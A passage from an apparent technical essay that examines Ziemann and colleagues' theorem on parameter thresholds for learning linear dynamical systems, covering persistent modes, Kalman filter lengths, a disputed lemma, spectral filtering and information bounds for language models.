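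They are necessary if the learner's own matrix also has exactly $p$ persistent modes. But a learner whose matrix has more persistent modes can use a few fewer parameters. In the example of the rooms, the matrix $bI$ has one parameter and predicts that each room's temperature will be $b$ times its present value. With $b = 1$, it models the average correctly but wrongly predicts that the difference will persist, which adds only $0.36 \times 1.19$, or about 0.43, to the error per step. In any system with a single real persistent mode, the learner can set $b$ equal to the persistent eigenvalue without representing the mode's direction, so one parameter is enough even in a thousand dimensions.

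With four persistent modes, the trick helps much less. The learner can use each of its $n - p$ spare dimensions to repeat one of the persistent eigenvalues, but each repetition saves at most one parameter. For the seven-dimensional system, this lowers the count from 28 to 25 at best. The minimum therefore lies between 25 and 28, well above the theorem's 16.

The minimum number of parameters needed against arbitrary small changes does not depend on whether the persistent eigenvalues repeat. With four distinct persistent eigenvalues, the theorem's bound is 4, but this minimum is still between 25 and 28. The informal statement about the square of the number of persistent eigenvalues is therefore true in every case, not only the worst one. Distinct eigenvalues lower the minimum only if the learner is given in advance which direction belongs to which eigenvalue.

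### The simulation

Ziemann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a seven-dimensional system. Its matrix consists of the Jordan block $J$ above, with eigenvalue 1, and three separate modes with eigenvalue 0.4. They estimate only the top-left $k \times k$ block of the matrix, using least squares (choosing the entries that minimise the squared prediction error on the data). They use far more than $2^7 = 128$ separate trajectories, to rule out lack of data as the source of error, and vary the trajectory length $T$. For $k$ below 4, the error grows with $T$. At $k = 4$, it drops to near zero and becomes much more stable.

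The errors in the table are calculated directly, assuming noise of variance 1, perfectly fitted entries and a prediction of zero for every component outside the block.

| $k$ | Parameters | Growth of the average excess error | Value at $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $T^5$ | over 80 million |
| 2 | 4 | $T^3$ | over 80,000 |
| 3 | 9 | $T$ | over 50 |
| 4 | 16 | none | 0.57 |
| 5 | 25 | none | 0.38 |
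| 6 | 36 | none | 0.19 |
| 7 | 49 | none | 0 |

Each of the three omitted modes with eigenvalue 0.4 adds about 0.19 to the error, the same amount as ignoring the temperature difference between the rooms. The "near zero" error at $k = 4$ is therefore 0.57, which looks tiny next to the errors of the smaller learners on a plot with a logarithmic axis.

The table also shows large improvements before the threshold. At $T = 100$, the error falls about a thousandfold from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$, and again from $k = 2$ to $k = 3$. The final step, to $k = 4$, cuts it by a factor of about a hundred or more, and differs from the earlier steps only in that the error stops growing with $T$. Scoring these learners by whether their error is below 1 would show no progress until $k = 4$, even though the error itself falls at every step.

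In a second run, Ziemann and colleagues change the block's eigenvalue to 1.1, and the error again diverges unless $k$ is at least 4. The error now grows exponentially, because the variance of the omitted components rises by a factor of at least 1.21 per step in the long run.

The learner's success with exactly 16 parameters does not confirm the theorem, because it depends on the coordinates and the simulation has no adversary. The persistent modes occupy the first four components of the state, which the learner estimates first. Suppose the first component also influences the fifth, with a coefficient of 0.001. The eigenvalues don't change, but the first component has a variance of about 360 billion after 100 steps, so the learner with $k = 4$, which ignores the fifth component, now has an excess error of almost a million at that step.

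If we mix all seven coordinates, every component of the state contains some of the persistent modes. The learner then fails even with $k = 6$ and 36 parameters, because it predicts zero for the seventh component, although a family with 28 well-chosen parameters would succeed. So the simulation is good evidence that errors on persistent modes diverge and errors on fading ones don't, but weak evidence about how many parameters a learner needs in general.

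### The threshold is gradual at finite lengths

The theorem is about the limit of infinite $T$, and real sequences end. How close does a learner have to get if the sequence has a fixed length? Take one mode with eigenvalue 1 and a learner whose coefficient is off by $\delta$. The added error at step $t$ is $\delta^2 t$, so the average over the sequence is

$$E_T \approx \frac{\delta^2 T}{2}$$

If we tolerate an average excess error of $r$, the mismatch may be as large as

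$$|\delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{2r}{T}}$$

For $r = 0.1$, this allows a mismatch of 0.045 at $T = 100$, 0.0045 at $T = 10{,}000$ and 0.00045 at $T = 1{,}000{,}000$. For a fading mode with eigenvalue 0.4, the allowed mismatch is about 0.29 at all three lengths.

At any finite length, a family can be good enough without containing the right matrix. For example, a learner with no continuous parameter might have to choose its coefficient from a list of preset values between 0 and 1. At $T = 100$, a list of 12 evenly spaced values always includes one that is close enough, while at $T = 10{,}000$ the list needs 112 values. The coefficient only has to be precise enough, and the number of digits this requires grows only with the logarithm of the length.

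Growing modes must be matched much more closely. With an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the same tolerance, the mismatch at $T = 100$ must be below about 0.00005, roughly a thousand times smaller than for an eigenvalue of 1. At $T = 200$ it must be below $10^{-8}$, which is smaller than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. If coefficients are stored in that format, even a family with enough parameters would eventually fail on such a system. The theorem's contrast between bounded and unbounded error assumes unlimited precision.

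The distinction between fading and persistent modes is blurred in the same way. A mode with eigenvalue 0.99 fades, so leaving it out adds a bounded error of at most 49 per step. Over 100 steps, the average added error is about 28, compared with about 50 for an eigenvalue of 1. The difference becomes clear only at greater lengths. At $T = 10{,}000$, the averages are 49 and 5,000.

Researchers who estimate linear systems from data often define the stability boundary relative to sequence length. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* calls a system "marginally stable" if its largest eigenvalue is below $1 + \gamma/T$, for some constant $\gamma$, because a shock then grows by at most a factor of $e^{\gamma}$ over a sequence of length $T$. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares theoretical error guarantees for systems whose largest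 eigenvalue magnitudes are 0.95, just above 1, and 4.95. The guarantees got worse as the magnitude increased, but only mildly when it crossed 1. These guarantees are upper limits on error for a learner whose model family contains the true system, so they don't contradict the theorem. They suggest that an eigenvalue of 1 has no special importance for a learner with enough parameters.

Such a learner may even estimate persistent modes more easily, because their signal grows over time while new shocks stay the same size. *A Tutorial on Concentration Bounds for System Identification* (2019) gives an estimation error that shrinks as $1/T$ in a marginally stable case, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for systems in which every mode fades. A mismatch of order $1/T$ is well within the tolerance of $\sqrt{2r/T}$ and adds an average excess error of order $1/T$, which vanishes as the sequence gets longer.

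### A threshold of misspecification

A family is misspecified if it does not contain the process that generated the data. These results show that the threshold is the point where the family stops being misspecified about the persistent modes. Misspecifying the fading modes adds only limited error. Below the threshold, more data cannot help because even the best matrix in the family is wrong, while above it ordinary estimation works. Ziemann and colleagues similarly describe the jump as one in the learner's bias (the error that remains with unlimited data).

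Control engineers make the same distinction when they simplify a large model. For air or water flowing past a flat plate, *Feedback control of unstable steady states of flow past a flat plate* (2009) keeps the unstable modes exactly and simplifies only the description of the stable ones. An earlier method could drop an unstable mode and produce a model without the instability. Dropping only stable modes can still cause a controller to fail. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) constructs an example in which a controller works on a simplified model that keeps every unstable mode, but makes the full system unstable by disturbing the omitted modes. Omitting a fading mode adds a fixed amount of error in passive prediction, but this need not hold when the predictions influence what happens next.

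A recent result on a different prediction problem supports the idea of counting only the difficult modes. In *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan (2026) study systems without noise, driven by known inputs that keep the outputs bounded. They define $k$ as the number of difficult modes, which include growing modes, slowly fading oscillations and modes that form Jordan blocks, but not ordinary real modes that fade, however slowly. The number of learned parameters their predictor needs is roughly proportional to $k$, whatever the dimension of the state. They tested four predictors, each with 16 learned parameters, on a system with 503 dimensions and $k = 3$. Theirs had an error at least a thousand times smaller than the best of the others.

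They also prove that a predictor combining fewer than $k$ fixed filters (weighted sums of past inputs and outputs), with a limit on the size of its coefficients, has an average error that never vanishes on some system. But the system in their proof is a delay line, which passes each input along a chain and outputs it after a set number of steps. All its eigenvalues are zero, and each input stops affecting it within $k$ steps. A minimum model size can therefore exist without any persistent mode. Persistent modes make the penalty for too small a model grow with the length of the sequence.

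## Hidden states: how much of the past a predictor needs

A predictor needs only the latest observation when the state is visible. Older observations also help if the state is hidden, because combining several noisy observations gives a better estimate of the state than using the latest one alone. Ziemann and colleagues claim that this creates a second threshold. They argue that on a random walk observed through noise, a linear predictor fails unless the number of past observations it uses grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

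The claim is false for the paper's measure of error, because a predictor that uses a single past observation keeps a bounded average error on this system, however long the sequence. A different threshold, equal to the number of persistent modes, does hold for hidden states.

### The Kalman filter on a noisy random walk

Suppose a quantity drifts as a random walk and an imprecise instrument measures it:

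$$x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

The shocks $w_t$ have variance 1 and the measurement errors $v_t$ have variance $R$. The Kalman filter keeps one number, $\hat{x}_t$, which is the best estimate of $x_t$ from the observations before step $t$. This is also the best prediction of $y_t$, because the measurement error has mean zero. Once $y_t$ arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the new reading:

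$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \hat{x}_t + L\,(y_t - \hat{x}_t)$$

The number $L$ is the Kalman gain (not the loss, which had the same letter earlier). The best gain depends on how uncertain the estimate already is. Let $P$ be the variance of $x_t - \hat{x}_t$. The best gain is then $L = P/(P+R)$. The new reading lowers the variance from $P$ to $PR/(P+R)$, and the next shock adds 1. After a while the two effects balance:

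$$P = \frac{PR}{P+R} + 1$$

With $R = 1$, this gives $P = 1.618$ and $L = 0.618$. The error in predicting $y_t$ has variance $P + R = 2.618$, and no predictor can do better if the noise is Gaussian.

To see how far back the filter looks, write $\rho = 1 - L$, so that $\hat{x}_{t+1} = \rho\,\hat{x}_t + L\,y_t$. Applying this repeatedly gives

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{k \ge 1} L\rho^{k-1}\, y_{t-k}$$

Here $\rho$ is 0.382, so the weights on past observations are 0.618, 0.236, 0.090, 0.034 and so on. They add up to 1.

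Each shock shifts the random walk permanently, but its best predictor soon gives old observations little weight, because recent readings already reflect every past shock. *No-Regret Prediction in Marginally Stable Systems* (2020) relies on the same fact for larger systems. Even if a system is not stable, its Kalman filter is, so the filter depends less and less on observations as they age. In *SLIP*, Rashidinejad, Jiao and Russell (2020) use the term "forecast memory" for the time this takes.

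A noisier instrument lengthens the forecast memory. In this example the measurement variance is $R = \rho/(1-\rho)^2$, so a variance of 9,900 corresponds to $\rho = 0.99$. The most recent observation then gets a weight of 0.01, and the weights take 69 steps to halve. Rashidinejad and colleagues also point out that in a system with many variables, one slow variable is enough to make the memory long. In a model of the heart and blood vessels, for example, the elasticity of the arteries changes over years while the heart muscle contracts within milliseconds. If the time step is short enough for the muscle, the memory of the arteries spans an enormous number of steps.

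### The claim that short filters fail

A linear filter of length $h$ predicts $y_t$ as $F_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + F_h y_{t-h}$, with the same weights at every step. Ziemann and colleagues state in their Theorem 4.1 that, on the noisy random walk, the average excess error of the best such filter goes to infinity with $T$ if $h$ grows more slowly than a certain multiple of $\log T$. The formula in the theorem divides by $\log(1-\rho)$, which is negative, but their commentary gives the intended length as

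$$h \sim \frac{\log T}{1-\rho}$$

They conclude that a poor signal-to-noise ratio, which pushes $\rho$ towards 1, requires many parameters.

The simplest possible filter is enough to test this. Let $h = 1$ and $F_1 = 1$, so that the prediction is the last observed value. Its error is

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = w_{t-1} + v_t - v_{t-1}$$

The position of the walk, the only quantity that grows, has cancelled out. With both noise variances equal to 1, the error variance is 3. The optimum is 2.618, so the excess is 0.382 at every step after the first, however many steps the sequence has. Under the theorem, the excess must diverge, because a fixed length of 1 grows more slowly than $\log T$.

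The claim still fails with a noisier instrument, because the last-value rule's error variance is $1 + \rho^2$ times the optimum, which is at most double.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof depends on how much the observations too old for the filter to use could still contribute. Suppose $n$ old positions of the walk are followed by the $h$ recent ones that the filter uses. If the recent positions leave little uncertainty about the old ones, ignoring the old ones adds little prediction error.

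Every recent position contains all the shocks from the first $n$ steps, so the matrix that maps shocks to positions contains a block of ones with $h$ rows and $n$ columns. Multiplying this block by its transpose gives a matrix whose entries are each a sum of $n$ ones. Each entry should therefore be $n$, which is $T - h$ in the paper's notation, but Lemma A.2 gives $h$.

The consequences show up in the variance of the last old position once the recent ones are known:

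| | Formula | Value for $n = 100$, $h = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| With the factor $h$ | $n - n^2/(h+1)$ | −2,400 |
| With the factor $n$ | $n - n^2/(n+1)$ | 0.99 |

The printed lemma gives a negative variance, so it must be wrong. The corrected value makes sense because the walk's next position determines the previous one to within about one shock.

Later in the proof, Ziemann and colleagues treat the subtracted term as if it stayed bounded, which leaves a remainder that grows with $T$. With the correct factor, the two leading terms cancel, and the lower bound on the excess error per step becomes approximately

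$$\frac{\rho^{2h}}{1-\rho^2}$$

This doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. For $h = 1$ and $\rho = 0.382$ it is 0.17, which is consistent with the 0.382 of the last-value rule.

These details come from the September 2024 preprint. The abstract of the 2025 published version keeps the claim that a linear filter can learn the random walk only if its length exceeds a threshold that depends on the memory length and the horizon. If learning means keeping the average error bounded, as it does in the preprint, the last-value rule is a counterexample to the published claim too.

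The corrected bound still proves a weaker theorem, about the total excess error instead of the average. Over $T$ steps the total is at least about $T\rho^{2h}/(1-\rho^2)$, which goes to infinity if $h$ grows more slowly than $\log T/\log(1/\rho)$. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $\log(1/\rho)$ is close to $1-\rho$, so this length is about $\log T/(1-\rho)$, as Ziemann and colleagues give. With $\rho = 0.382$ and a million steps, one weight leaves a total excess of about 382,000, while the best eight weights bring it below 1. But a language model's loss is an average per token, as is the excess error in the rest of their paper, and a total that grows in proportion to $T$ is a fixed error per step.

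### Cutting off the Kalman filter

The logarithm also appears if we take the Kalman filter's weights and simply drop those beyond the first $h$. The dropped part of the prediction equals $\rho^h \hat{x}_{t-h}$, the filter's own estimate from $h$ steps earlier multiplied by a small number. That estimate follows the walk, so its variance grows roughly as $t$, and the average excess error is about

$$\rho^{2h}\,\frac{T}{2}$$

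Keeping this below 1 for a million steps takes about 7 observations if $\rho = 0.382$ and about 650 if $\rho = 0.99$. The number of observations required grows with $\log T$.

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition for general systems without growing modes, and shows that a window of order $\log T/(1-\rho)$ is enough to approximate the Kalman filter as closely as desired. The theorem of Ziemann and colleagues would have shown that a window of this length is also necessary.

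It isn't necessary, because cutting the filter off is a bad way to shorten it. The remaining weights add up to $1 - \rho^h$ instead of 1, so the prediction is always slightly too close to zero, and the error grows as the walk moves away from zero. This is the same mismatch on a persistent mode as in the visible-state case. Dividing the remaining weights by $1 - \rho^h$ removes the mismatch.

The best weights do better still. When both noise variances are 1, they are 2/3 and 1/3 for $h = 2$, and 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8 for $h = 3$. The table compares them with the cut-off filter.

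| Length $h$ | Excess of the best filter, at any length $T$ | Excess of the cut-off Kalman filter, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | about 73,000 |
| 2 | 0.049 | about 10,600 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | about 1,550 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | about 230 |
| 7 | 0.000003 | about 0.7 |

There is a general formula for the middle column. A filter whose weights add up to 1 in effect predicts the next change, $y_t - y_{t-1}$, from the previous $h - 1$ changes. Neighbouring changes share one measurement error, and changes further apart are independent. The best filter's error variance, as a multiple of the optimum, works out as

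$$\frac{1-\rho^{2h+2}}{1-\rho^{2h}} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{1}{h}$$

So a hundred past observations bring the error variance within 1% of the optimum for any sequence length and any amount of measurement noise. Fifty-five observations are enough when $\rho = 0.99$, and three when $\rho = 0.382$. Ziemann and colleagues are right that a noisier instrument makes a longer filter useful, but on this system the extra length improves accuracy and is not needed to keep the error bounded.

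### The shortest filter that keeps the error bounded

For other systems, a filter of length 1 can fail. The result below gives the filter length needed in general for systems that produce one number per step.

Let $A$ now describe only the persistent part of the system, with $p$ modes, and let $C$ be the row of $p$ numbers that turns the state of this part into its contribution to the observation. Assume that the system is observable, meaning that a long enough series of noise-free observations would reveal the whole state. Take the persistent state as it was $h$ steps ago and call it $u$. Apart from recent noise and fading modes, whose effects stay bounded, the next observation is $CA^h u$, and the $h$ observations before it are $CA^{h-1}u, \dots, CAu, Cu$. The error of the filter is therefore

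$$\left(CA^h - F_1 CA^{h-1} - \dots - F_h C\right)u \;+\; \text{bounded terms}$$

The variance of $u$ grows in every direction, as in the visible case. The error stays bounded only if the row in brackets is zero, so $CA^h$ must be a linear combination of the $h$ rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{h-1}$.

Observability means that the first $p$ of these rows are linearly independent. If $h$ is less than $p$, no choice of weights can bring the bracket close to zero, and the average excess error grows at least in proportion to $T$. If $h = p$, some choice of weights makes the bracket zero. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every $p \times p$ matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, which expresses $A^p$ as a combination of lower powers, and the coefficients of that combination give the weights. The minimum filter length is therefore $p$ for any sequence length.

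A random walk has one persistent mode, so one past observation is enough. Now let the walk have a slope that itself drifts as a random walk, so that there are two persistent modes, both with eigenvalue 1. The last-value rule fails here, because the change from one step to the next contains the slope, whose variance grows without limit. Two observations are enough, with the prediction

$$\hat{y}_t = 2y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}$$

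This rule continues the line through the last two points. If all the noise variances are 1, its error variance is 9 at every step, compared with an optimum of about 5.6.

Short filters amplify measurement noise more as the number of modes increases. Suppose a noisy instrument reads only the first component of the four-mode chain simulated in the previous section. The shortest filter with bounded error has the weights 4, −6, 4 and −1, and it multiplies the measurement variance by 70. For a chain of ten modes, the factor is 184,756. Ran-Milo and colleagues' predictor for systems without noise has a related problem. Its weights on the last $k$ outputs, one for each difficult mode, can be exponentially large in $k$, so they amplify any error in the other components. A longer filter can average out much of the noise, which is a reason to use one even when $p$ observations are enough to prevent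 divergence.

This threshold resembles the one Ziemann and colleagues were looking for. The error diverges below it and can stay bounded at or above it. Unlike the threshold for visible states, it doesn't depend on an adversary choosing the system, because a filter shorter than $p$ fails on every observable system with $p$ persistent modes.

It counts past observations, however, and these do not always correspond to adjustable parameters. The rule $2y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}$ uses two past observations but has no adjustable parameters. A learner must fit all $p$ weights only if it doesn't know the eigenvalues in advance. The parameter count then matches the visible case, where $p$ parameters were enough for each predicted number. With several instruments, fewer time steps may be enough, because each step supplies more than one reading.

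Ziemann and colleagues compare the filter length to a transformer's context length, the amount of preceding text the model can use. A longer linear filter has more parameters because each past observation needs its own weight. But a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so its context can be lengthened without making the model larger. A minimum filter length would therefore correspond to a minimum context length, and would not explain why small models fail when large ones with the same context succeed.

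### The count depends on the form of the predictor

On the noisy random walk, the recursive form of the Kalman filter stores one number, $\hat{x}_t$, and has one parameter, $L$, yet its prediction depends on the entire past. Here are four predictors for $\rho = 0.99$ over a million steps. The optimal error variance is 10,000.

| Predictor | Adjustable parameters | Numbers stored | Average excess, relative to the optimum |
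|---|---|---|---|
| Last observed value | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| Kalman filter cut off at 55 observations | 55 | 55 | about 1,650% |
| Best filter of length 55 | 55 | 55 | 1% |
| Recursive Kalman filter | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cut-off filter does much worse than a rule with no parameters, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from a parameter count without knowing how the predictor uses its parameters.

For a hidden state with $n$ dimensions and one observed number, a recursive predictor needs at most $2n$ parameters, $n$ for the eigenvalues and $n$ for the gains. Ziemann and colleagues acknowledge this point and count $d_X(d_X + d_Y)$ parameters for a family that predicts optimally, where $d_X$ is the dimension of the state and $d_Y$ the number of observed values. They study finite filters because the dimension of the state may be large or unknown. Sattar and colleagues also note that their window of past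 observations needs more parameters and memory than the true Kalman filter, although its predictions are nearly the same.

A finite filter is longer than the recursive form but easier to fit. Fitting the recursive form is a non-convex problem, in which a search can get stuck far from the best answer. The weights of a finite filter enter the prediction linearly, so ordinary least squares finds the best ones. Spectral methods keep this advantage without a separate weight for each past observation.

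The method of Rashidinejad and colleagues, SLIP, uses the structure of the Kalman weights. For a single hidden mode, these weights are a multiple of $1, \rho, \rho^2, \dots$, and such sequences resemble one another for nearby values of $\rho$. SLIP computes a small set of fixed patterns in advance, by taking the leading eigenvectors of the matrix with entries

$$H_{ij} = \frac{1 + (-1)^{i+j}}{2(i+j-1)}$$

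Each pattern is a filter that turns the whole history into one number. The learner then only has to learn how to combine these numbers. The patterns are the same for every system, so they add no learned parameters.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that about $\log^2 T$ patterns are enough if the Kalman filter's decay rates are real numbers, like $\rho$ here. The total excess error then grows only as a power of $\log T$, even when $\rho$ is very close to 1. For a million steps and one hidden mode, about 370 patterns bring their bound on the mismatch between the true sequence and the closest combination below 0.001. An unrestricted filter has a million separate weights. In their simulations, SLIP also predicted better than both a fixed-window filter and an earlier spectral method.

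The result changes sharply if the decay rates can be complex, so that the weights oscillate as they fade. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the number of fixed patterns needed then grows in proportion to $T$, because oscillations of different frequencies are too dissimilar for a few patterns to approximate them all. Yet any one of these systems with a two-dimensional state has a recursive predictor with at most four parameters, so the growth with $T$ comes entirely from the form of the predictor.

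Other spectral methods relax some of these limits. According to *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), the original 2017 method worked for marginally stable systems, with guarantees that don't depend on the dimension of the hidden state, but it didn't cover asymmetric transition matrices. *A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* (2026) describes a more recent extension to asymmetric, marginally stable systems, also with guarantees that don't depend on the dimension.

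*Provable Length Generalization in Sequence Prediction via Spectral Filtering* (2024) limits how much of the past the predictor can use. For systems without noise, it proves that over $T$ steps, a window of $T^{1/3}$ steps can compete with the full history if the predictor has one additional term for a past output. For a million steps, the window is 100 steps. The comparison is again based on total error, which may exceed the full-history predictor's by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average difference per step goes to zero.

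### How many bits the past requires

Counting the numbers a predictor stores has the same weakness as counting parameters, because a single number with unlimited digits can hold any amount of information. Counting the bits the predictor must remember is more informative.

For a random walk, the position after $t$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$. Recording it to within about one unit takes roughly $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 t$ bits, or 10 bits after a million steps. Recording a mode with eigenvalue 1.1 to the same precision takes far more, about 15 bits after 100 steps and 139 after 1,000, and each further step adds $\log_2 1.1$, or 0.14 bits.

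The same rate appears in the data-rate theorem of control theory. Suppose a sensor watches a linear system and sends a limited number of bits per step to an estimator elsewhere. The theorem says that the estimator can keep its error bounded only if the rate is at least

$$\sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

bits per step. The reasoning for one mode is short. If the estimator knows the state to within an interval of some width, one step of the system multiplies that width by $|\lambda|$. A message of $r$ bits can divide the interval into $2^r$ parts, so $2^r$ must be at least $|\lambda|$ or the interval keeps widening. Modes with eigenvalue 1 or −1 add nothing to the sum, which fits the slow logarithmic growth for the random walk.

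The theorem therefore separates two kinds of persistent mode that the parameter threshold does not distinguish. Growing modes need a fixed number of new bits at every step. For modes with magnitude exactly 1, the bit rate can be as close to zero as we like, even though their shocks never fade.

### The stored history of a language model

For text, the corresponding quantity is the mutual information between the two halves of a passage, which is the information they share. Chen and colleagues establish a minimum for what a model must store. They define the history state as the smallest record of earlier tokens that, together with the current token, determines all of the model's predictions. In a transformer, this record consists of vectors called keys and values, which the model saves for each earlier token. In a state-space model such as Mamba, it is the hidden state.

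Their proof follows the information through the model. Everything that the first half contributes to the predictions for the second half must pass through the history state and the current token. Processing cannot add information about the first half, so the shared information that the model can reproduce is at most what these two can hold:

$$I_{\text{model}} \le c \cdot \dim(z) + \ln V$$

Here $\dim(z)$ is how many numbers the history state contains, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is a constant that reflects the precision of each number. The history state must therefore grow at least as fast as the shared information.

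This requirement differs from strong long-range correlation, which Ziemann and colleagues present as the source of their threshold. Chen and colleagues describe a text that repeats one randomly chosen token forever. The first and last tokens are perfectly correlated however far apart they are, but the two halves share only the identity of one token, so a model needs to remember only that. A persistent mode without noise behaves the same way. Chen and colleagues also construct two families of Gaussian sequences in which the correlation between distant points fades at the same rate, but the information shared by the two halves grows as a power of the length in one family and only logarithmically in the other.

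Text seems to belong to the first family, although estimates of the exponent $\beta$ in Hilberg's hypothesis vary widely. Chen and colleagues cite values of about 0.5 from Hilberg's data on at most 100 characters, 0.82 from a related measurement on sequences of up to 200 elements, and 0.95 from compression of much longer texts. They think the compression estimate is probably too high, because no compression program removes all the redundancy from text.

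For their own measurements, Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters to approximate the true probabilities of English. One estimate compares the model's loss on the second half of a passage with and without the first half. The other compares the loss after the correct first half with the loss after a first half from a different passage. On books published before 1919 and on Wikipedia, both estimates gave a clear power law over thousands of tokens. The method can detect only the dependence that Llama has learned, and they think both estimates of the exponent are probably too low.

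With an exponent of 0.6, within the range of the earlier estimates, a passage 1,000 times as long carries about 63 times as much information across its midpoint. For a random walk, going from 1,000 steps to a million only doubles the number of bits. The state of a fixed-size recurrent model is therefore a more plausible bottleneck for text than for a system with a small set of persistent modes.

Still, the result doesn't imply that the error per token grows without limit. Let $I$ be the information shared by the halves and $b$ the most that the history state and current token can hold, both in nats. The model's total excess loss on the second half is then at least $I - b$. If $I$ grows as $T^{0.6}$ and $b$ stays fixed, this lower bound grows without limit, but the bound per token, averaged over $T/2$ tokens, shrinks roughly as $T^{-0.4}$. The actual loss per token can be larger than this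 bound, and it did rise with length for small Mamba models on the synthetic sequences. On text, the finite vocabulary keeps the loss per token of the best model of each size below a fixed ceiling.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on passages of 4,096 tokens from the old books. A GPT-2-type transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well near the start, but the transformer did better at later positions. In another comparison, a transformer with 355 million parameters did worse than a Mamba model with 790 million at first but caught up towards the end. Chen and colleagues describe sufficient storage as only a necessary condition for modelling long texts, since a model can store enough and still predict badly.

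## From next-step error to tasks with many steps

Ziemann and colleagues prove their theorems about next-step error but present the threshold as an analogue of the abrupt appearance of abilities such as multi-step reasoning. The argument extends to forecasts many steps ahead, which need the same number of parameters but much more precise values for them. It extends less well to tasks that need many correct steps in a row. In those tasks, small errors compound at every model size, and success can rise smoothly as models make fewer errors.

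### Three kinds of long-range prediction

"Long-range prediction" can mean at least three things:

- In late next-step prediction, the predictor sees the true sequence up to a distant position and predicts only the next element. The theorems are about this case.
- In forecasting, the predictor sees the sequence up to some position and predicts the element $H$ steps later, without seeing anything in between.
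- In execution, a model has to produce $H$ correct steps itself, each building on the last, and one mistake usually spoils the result.

A random walk with shocks of variance 1 shows how much next-step error and long-range error can differ. Suppose a predictor uses a coefficient of 0.99 instead of the true value, 1. After 10,000 steps, its next-step prediction has an added squared error of about 1 on average, on top of an unavoidable 1. Its forecast 100 steps ahead has an added error of about 4,000, on top of an unavoidable 100. This forecast is unlike executing a task with many steps, because no one can compute future shocks. But if the model is given each shock and asked for the running total, every step has a right answer, and performance depends on how often the model makes a mistake.

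### How forecast errors compound

A one-step model can forecast several steps ahead by treating each prediction as the next observation. With a coefficient $b$, its forecast $H$ steps ahead is $b^H x_t$, while the best forecast is $a^H x_t$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.99$, the model's forecast 100 steps ahead is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the present level, and the best forecast equals the present level.

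The table shows the gap $a^H - b^H$ for three modes, each with a coefficient that is too low by 0.01.

| Horizon $H$ | $a = 0.4$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.096 | 0.23 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.63 | about 8,250 |

The distinction between fading and persistent modes also matters for forecasts. A mistake about a fading mode disappears from long forecasts because the correct forecast for that mode goes to zero, while a mistake about a persistent mode grows with the horizon.

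The number of parameters needed does not change, at least when the state is visible. A learner has bounded next-step error if its matrix $B$ agrees with the true matrix $A$ on the persistent subspace. Since $A$ maps that subspace into itself, $B^H$ then agrees with $A^H$ there as well, for every $H$. What changes is the precision. For a mode with eigenvalue 1 and a small mismatch $\delta$, the forecast is off by about $H\delta$ times the present level. Keeping the average excess error below $r$ over $T$ steps therefore requires

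$$|\delta| \le \frac{1}{H}\sqrt{\frac{2r}{T}}$$

So a forecast 100 steps ahead allows only a hundredth of the mismatch that next-step prediction allows, or 0.000045 for $r = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$.

A forecast can be useless even with the right matrix, because noise adds error that more parameters cannot reduce. If each step adds noise with variance 1, the variance of this error 100 steps ahead is 100 for a random walk and about 900 million for an eigenvalue of 1.1.

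### Fitting one step or many

A forecaster can avoid feeding predictions back by fitting a separate predictor for each future step. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on linear systems. It also tests a compromise, a one-step model whose coefficients minimise the error over all $H$ steps. George Pappas and Nikolai Matni co-wrote both this paper and the paper on emergence.

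When the state is visible, the one-step model performs best. For all three methods, the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations, but it is smallest for the one-step model and largest for the separate predictors. The separate predictors have to learn $H$ sets of coefficients, even though one matrix determines them all.

The order reverses if the state is hidden and the learner wrongly treats the latest observation as the whole state. The separate predictors then have the smallest error with unlimited data. In one example, a system has two modes with eigenvalue 0.9 in a chain, and the learner observes only the first component, with noise. The fitted one-step coefficient is 0.99, so the fitted model represents fading modes as a single, almost persistent one. For 20 steps ahead, it forecasts 80% of the current reading,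 while the best forecast from that reading is 37% of it. A model that is too simple can therefore worsen forecasts well beyond the next step even when no mode persists, although the added error stays bounded in this case.

Somalwar and colleagues also studied systems approaching marginal stability, where the largest eigenvalue reaches 1. If the state is a single number and the system has no inputs, the difference between the methods vanishes in this limit. For larger systems, some difference remains if any other eigenvalue stays below 1. In simulations with eigenvalues $a$ and 0.75 and a horizon of 5, the gap did not shrink as they raised $a$ from 0.5 to 0.9. Their proofs require every eigenvalue to have a magnitude below 1, so the results apply near marginal stability but not to modes that persist indefinitely. They found no sudden change near marginal stability.

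### Next-token training and the length of the output

Tokens need a different measure of error, because a wrong token is not "too low by 0.01". Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use the Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole sequences of $H$ tokens:

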